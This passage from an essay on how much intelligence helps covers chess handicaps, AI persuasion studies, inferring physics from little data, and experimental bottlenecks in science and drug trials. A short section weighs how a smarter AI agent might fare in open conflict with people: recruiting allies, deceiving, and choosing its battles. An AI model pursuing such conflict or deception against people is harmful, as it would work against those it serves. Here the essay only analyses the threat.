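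Training can increase the handicap that a program is able to overcome. By 2025, developers had trained versions of another program, Leela, to play with missing pieces, and these could beat grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Such a program has learned to avoid exchanges and set problems that people find hard to solve quickly. But some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A player with only a king will lose to a king and queen if the opponent knows the standard method, even if that player is a superintelligence.

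### Can AI talk people into things?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of persuasion, at least when it means getting people to act against their own interests. Most large experiments have tested whether AI can change political opinions, which is easier.

In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) showed about 26,000 Americans short messages written by 24 language models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the benefit of size seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the larger models already did almost perfectly.

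A single message gives a model little chance to respond to someone's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and another team, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain that included conversations with 19 models on hundreds of political issues. Larger models were still more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about five points.

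Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

So the gains from scale diminish, as they do with more precise weather measurements, but the experiments don't show a limit. Small shifts in opinion can also matter. In another 2025 experiment, by Hause Lin and colleagues, a conversation with an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. A lasting shift of that size would decide many elections, but voters outside an experiment can end the conversation, and they also hear from the other side.

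Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), 1,242 people took part in an online quiz with money at stake. Either an AI or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding tried to talk each quiz taker into a right or wrong answer. The AI succeeded about eight percentage points more often overall. It was also better than the human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

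This is some evidence against the prediction, but the human persuaders had no special training and the sums were small. The quiz takers also believed they were choosing the answer that would earn them money. Deceiving people about a trivia question is much easier than persuading them to do something they know will harm them, although an agent that was good enough at deception might rarely need to persuade them in this way.

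### From games to open conflict

Chess probably exaggerates the advantage of intelligence in some ways. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games before facing a human. In a real conflict, each side hides its plans, information is often wrong, and nobody can replay a lost war. Factories, supplies and numbers also matter, and an agent that starts with very little may be like a chess player with only a king, who cannot win however well they play.

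In some ways, chess may understate a smarter agent's advantage. A chess program can't recruit its opponent's pieces, delay the game until it is stronger or choose a different game. The conquistadors, by contrast, won largely by finding allies among their opponents' enemies. An agent that could choose when and how to compete could avoid the contests it would lose. But its opponents would also have options that chess players lack. They could cooperate against it, refuse to deal with it or cut off its supplies.

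People can also protect themselves by being unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will break even in the long run against any opponent, however intelligent. People are bad at choosing randomly without a die, so a clever opponent could beat them by noticing their habits. Choosing at random works only when the two sides' options are evenly matched, though, so a general who attacks at random with a much weaker army will usually still lose.

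Short persuasion experiments leave out even more, because a participant talks to one AI for a few minutes about a subject chosen by researchers and has no reason to be suspicious. These experiments can't show whether an AI in a long conflict would build up trust over months, or whether people would learn to distrust it after the first deception.

People in a conflict could have their own AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading partly because they set a machine against an unaided person. If the defenders had an AI they could trust that was nearly as capable as the attacker's, the attacker's advantage would depend on the gap between the two systems, which could be much smaller than the gap between either system and a person.

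## How far can thought replace experiments, materials and time?

An agent that wants to cure a disease or build a new machine first has to find out how part of the world works, unlike a chess player, who knows the rules before the game starts. People learn how the world works mostly by experiment, which takes time, equipment and materials. A much more intelligent agent might need fewer experiments, because it could learn more from each one and from facts people already know.

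### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim of this kind in a short story, *That Alien Message*, in which physicists on Earth work out much of another universe's physics after seeing a few frames of video. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker about once a second, and over seven weeks the flickers transmit a picture of the other universe, about 4.2 million bits in size. Another picture comes ten years later, then another. They are frames of a video sent by aliens who live far more slowly than people do.

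Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, and would be considering it directly, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

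Some arithmetic supports the claim. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 bits could in principle pick out one theory from a billion. A webcam frame can hold millions of bits. Defenders of the claim add that the equations of general relativity, written as a computer program, might take up less than a kilobyte. Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what they are used to.

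titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replies that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. A bit helps an observer choose between two theories only if the theories predict different values for it. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ far too little about a falling apple for a webcam to record the difference, so thousands of extra frames would not help.

The frames don't even favour Newton's theory over other explanations. In his theory all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times as hard. An observer who had never heard of the Earth would find it simpler to suppose that the ground pulls equally on everything,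 or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as the apple. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

titotal illustrates the essay with one picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that produced them contained neither theory of gravity, so even a perfect reasoner could not have found the true laws behind them.

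Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Mathematicians had invented the geometry of general relativity before Einstein needed it, so a far more intelligent agent might well include the theory in a long list of possibilities. titotal objects that listing the theory isn't enough and that the agent must also be able to use what it has learned. This is the stronger point, because engineers who design satellite navigation have to correct for general relativity, and an agent with a thousand theories that all fitted the motion of the falling apple would not know which correction to make.

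The story itself partly supports titotal. The fifth, sixth and seventh frames look almost exactly as the physicists expect, so they add very little, even though each contains as many bits as the first. The humans also depend on the aliens' experiments and laboratories. Before they can build anything in the other universe, they read the aliens' physics papers and trick an alien into mixing some chemicals for them.

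Very little data can be enough for someone who already knows a lot. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay on what machine intelligence could achieve, mentions a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven. They could recognise him from about 168 bits because they already knew what he looked like. A real superintelligence would also start with a great deal of knowledge, as titotal acknowledges. It would have humanity's scientific records, so it is more useful to ask how much it could infer from those.

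### Could an AI trained on the knowledge of 1911 discover general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing this by training an AI on everything people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he said existing systems did not generate new scientific hypotheses of that calibre. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, which he defines in The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) as a system with all human cognitive abilities.

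General relativity is a good example because Einstein had so little data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds (a hundredth of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's theory gave this number without any adjustment, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains.

But a theory can explain a known result and still be wrong. Einstein also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate implied, though his own calculation in 1911 had given the smaller figure. He found the theory mostly by reasoning, but astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to determine which figure was right.

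Nobody has yet built an AI that passes the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light particles. It failed most of the time and often just imitated the language of old physics books.

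A larger model shows how hard it is to set up a fair test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English from before 1931. Its answers still reflected information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later facts can get into the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. Poor scans are another problem. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. A historical model may therefore fail simply because it had too little readable text, or succeed because the answer was in its training data.

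Researchers can't avoid these problems by testing a modern model, because the discovery may be in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a fairly small language model had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the known facts. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, including Einstein's reinterpretation of equations that Hendrik Lorentz already had. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time with the names disguised, which is about chance. Even with the names disguised, it got the Einstein case right every time, because it could recognise the formula.

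Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models will fail for a deeper reason, which is that they cannot invent new explanations. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he calls this abduction and distinguishes it from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which finds general rules in many examples. He expects that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not invent the assumptions themselves, because there was too little data to generalise from.

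Some evidence fits this view. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different, wrong law for each. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues observe that the best-known AI systems in science have moved from searching for explicit equations to making accurate predictions without a clear theory. They think AI still cannot ask the right questions or invent guiding principles.

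However, past failures can't establish Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it relied on ideas already in the literature. And even if Zahavy is right about language models, a superintelligence might work differently.

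### Two ways to shorten a ten-year project

Suppose people would spend ten years on a project, two thinking and eight running experiments one after another. An AI could shorten it by thinking faster or by choosing experiments so well that it needs only a quarter as many.

| What the AI changes | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Thinks 1,000 times faster | 18 hours | 8 years | 8 years |
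| Needs a quarter as many experiments | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Both | 18 hours | 2 years | 2 years |

Thinking a thousand times faster saves almost two years, and thinking a million times faster would save less than one more day. Needing fewer experiments saves six years. Both sides can therefore agree that machines will think extremely fast and still disagree about whether the project will take eight years or a few months, because they disagree about how many experiments a better thinker could do without.

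How much time a superintelligence could save depends on how wasteful today's experiments are. It could save most of the eight years if scientists are like the player in the guessing game who tries one number at a time, but very little if they are already more like the player who keeps halving the range.

AI systems differ in how well they experiment. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language models proposed experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws and tried to explain what they found. GPT-5.5 quickly found flexible equations that made accurate predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave better explanations of the strangest worlds because it kept refining its ideas. But a simulated experiment takes almost no time or materials, so the results don't show how much laboratory time a better experimenter would save.

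A calculation published in November 2026 is an example of AI speeding up only the thinking. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to work on quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. He obtained a finite answer for a process where the traditional approximation gives infinity. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said that so much work would once have taken years and now probably takes a few months. But the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim said the calculation did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity, and another critic said it contained no testable hypotheses.

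Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but they lack experimental evidence to choose between them, as Science 2.0 points out. An AI that proposed a hundred more candidates would not help much unless it also found a practical way to test them.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, criticised the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism". He accepted that people could build machines as intelligent as themselves, and probably more so. But he argued that no one could learn how cells age just by reading everything scientists have written, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would discover nothing new about particles without a collider. He added that computer simulations would not remove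 the wait for experiments, because someone would have to check them against real cells, which grow no faster than before.

*Think Twice* replies that an AI could run experiments faster, use them more efficiently, run many at once or choose better ones. A more intelligent agent might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would learn from a thousand. The essay also lists inventions that seem to have been possible long before anyone thought of them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Telescopes and microscopes are only about four centuries old, although lenses have existed for at least 2,700 years.

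These examples count against Kelly's strongest statements. People sometimes have all the facts and materials they need for an invention for centuries without noticing, as biologists did for a shorter time with CRISPR. But in hindsight we remember the inventions that turned out to need no further experiments, and we can't easily count the ideas that looked just as promising and would have failed. A balloon is also much easier to test than a treatment for ageing, because it might take decades to find out whether people who get the treatment live longer.

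Better thinking can also make experiments cheaper. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares two attempts to build an aeroplane. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design, which had worked in small models, crashed into the Potomac River at full size. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They still relied on experiments, but they chose a quick and cheap kind, so they needed far less money than Langley.

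### What the atomic bomb cost

Mukunda's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and brought some of the world's best physicists together at Los Alamos, a little like Amodei's "country of geniuses". Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went on the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium.

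The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. However well and quickly an agent designed the bomb, it could not have built one without factories.

But an input's share of the cost is a poor guide to how much a better version would be worth. Scientists also designed the processes inside the plants, so part of the 80% paid for putting their ideas into practice. The project also built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, because nobody knew in advance which would work best. A more intelligent planner might have seen which method to use and saved far more than the budget of Los Alamos. Similarly, in the ten-year project, better choices save more time than faster thinking does.

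### Drugs designed with AI

Clinical trials offer a more recent test of whether AI can reduce the number of experiments. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of these drugs had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly check safety. This was well above the historical industry average. In phase II trials, which look for signs that a drug works, about 40% had succeeded, close to the usual rate, though few of the drugs had reached phase II.

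AI seemed good at finding molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet clearly better than people at finding ones that treat the disease. Predicting whether a drug will work requires knowing how the disease works, and it may be that nobody knows that yet. The results also came from AI much less capable than today's, so we can't tell from them what current systems can do, let alone what a superintelligence could.

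Much better predictions would save money and effort before they saved time. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and each successful drug spends eight years in them. If AI raised the success rate to one in five, companies would need to test half as many drugs for each success, but each successful drug would still take eight years. Mukunda likewise says that intelligence might improve the success rate of experiments on living systems but could not avoid the years they take. To shorten those years, an AI would have to find early signs that reliably predict a drug's long-term effects, and researchers would first have to check those signs against long trials.

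### The puzzle of 2026

In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Yet the economist Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that most people live much as they did before: they commute, work at a computer and collect a salary. Productivity has grown fairly well but not amazingly, and slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. Smith quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged", and Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be incremental.

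The choice of achievements explains part of the puzzle. Mathematicians prize these problems for their difficulty, not their economic value. A proof that idealised fluids can reach infinite speeds doesn't help engineers build better aeroplanes, and the new method for 3SUM would save hardly any work on a list of realistic length. AI could probably solve many more famous problems without visibly affecting the economy, even if the returns to intelligence were high elsewhere.

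Slow adoption could explain much of the rest. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. If AI follows the same pattern, the organisations that have changed most should benefit first. Anthropic fits this prediction, although AI is unusually easy to adopt at an AI company. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge, and METR found that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed.

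Teslo blames bottlenecks, such as governance and other sources of friction. The arithmetic of the ten-year project applies here too. If thinking makes up a fifth of a product's cost, making the thinking free can cut that cost by at most 20%. A bottleneck keeps the returns to intelligence low while it lasts, but quicker approvals or automated laboratories could raise them. If the returns were low for some deeper reason, removing the bottlenecks would make little difference.

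AI's abilities are also uneven. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average. Models often reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempt. A score of 82% may be much less useful to an employer than it sounds, because someone still has to find and correct the faults. The test covers only one organisation's work, but it helps explain how AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians could not, yet still not replace an ordinary researcher.

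Finally, the returns to intelligence may really be low. Smith suggests that people may already be close to the best possible at a few things, such as judgement and finding patterns in sparse data. In his example, the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but sounds like any fairly clever person when he recommends a place for lunch. The example is plausible because a perfect lunch recommendation would hardly be better than a good one, but it is weak evidence about tasks with more room for improvement, such as designing a drug.

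The quiet year is weak evidence for low returns, because we would expect a similar year under the other explanations. Suppose each of the four explanations starts with a 25% chance of being true. If the probability of a year like 2026 were 95% under low returns and 90% under each of the others, the chance of low returns would rise only from 25% to 26%.

A better test is fields where AI is capable, people already use it and slow processes don't hold up the work. Mathematics is the clearest case, and more intelligence has made an enormous difference there. Low returns to intelligence therefore can't be a general explanation, though they could still apply to work that depends on scarce facts. There is more direct evidence for bottlenecks and uneven ability, and slow adoption has a good historical precedent.

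### If each mind stops improving, more minds could still matter

Smith thinks machine intelligence could greatly increase productivity even if no single machine became as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. The most obvious reason is that AI is a form of physical capital, so an economy can produce more of it by reinvesting part of its output in data centres. The number of human minds, by contrast, depends on birth rates, which no one knows how to raise by much. Smith compares being able to make more AI to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city.

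If the number of AI workers doubled every two years, there would be 32 times as many after a decade. They could not finish the ten-year project in less than eight years if its experiments had to be done one after another, but they could start projects that nobody has time for now. Those projects would also need laboratories and materials, so if the number of laboratories stayed the same, most of the new workers would have to wait to use one.

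Extra copies would help more with work that needs attention but little equipment. A doctor may have ten minutes for each patient. An AI no more intelligent than the doctor could spend the equivalent of several weeks on one patient's records and the relevant research, and another copy could do the same for the next patient.
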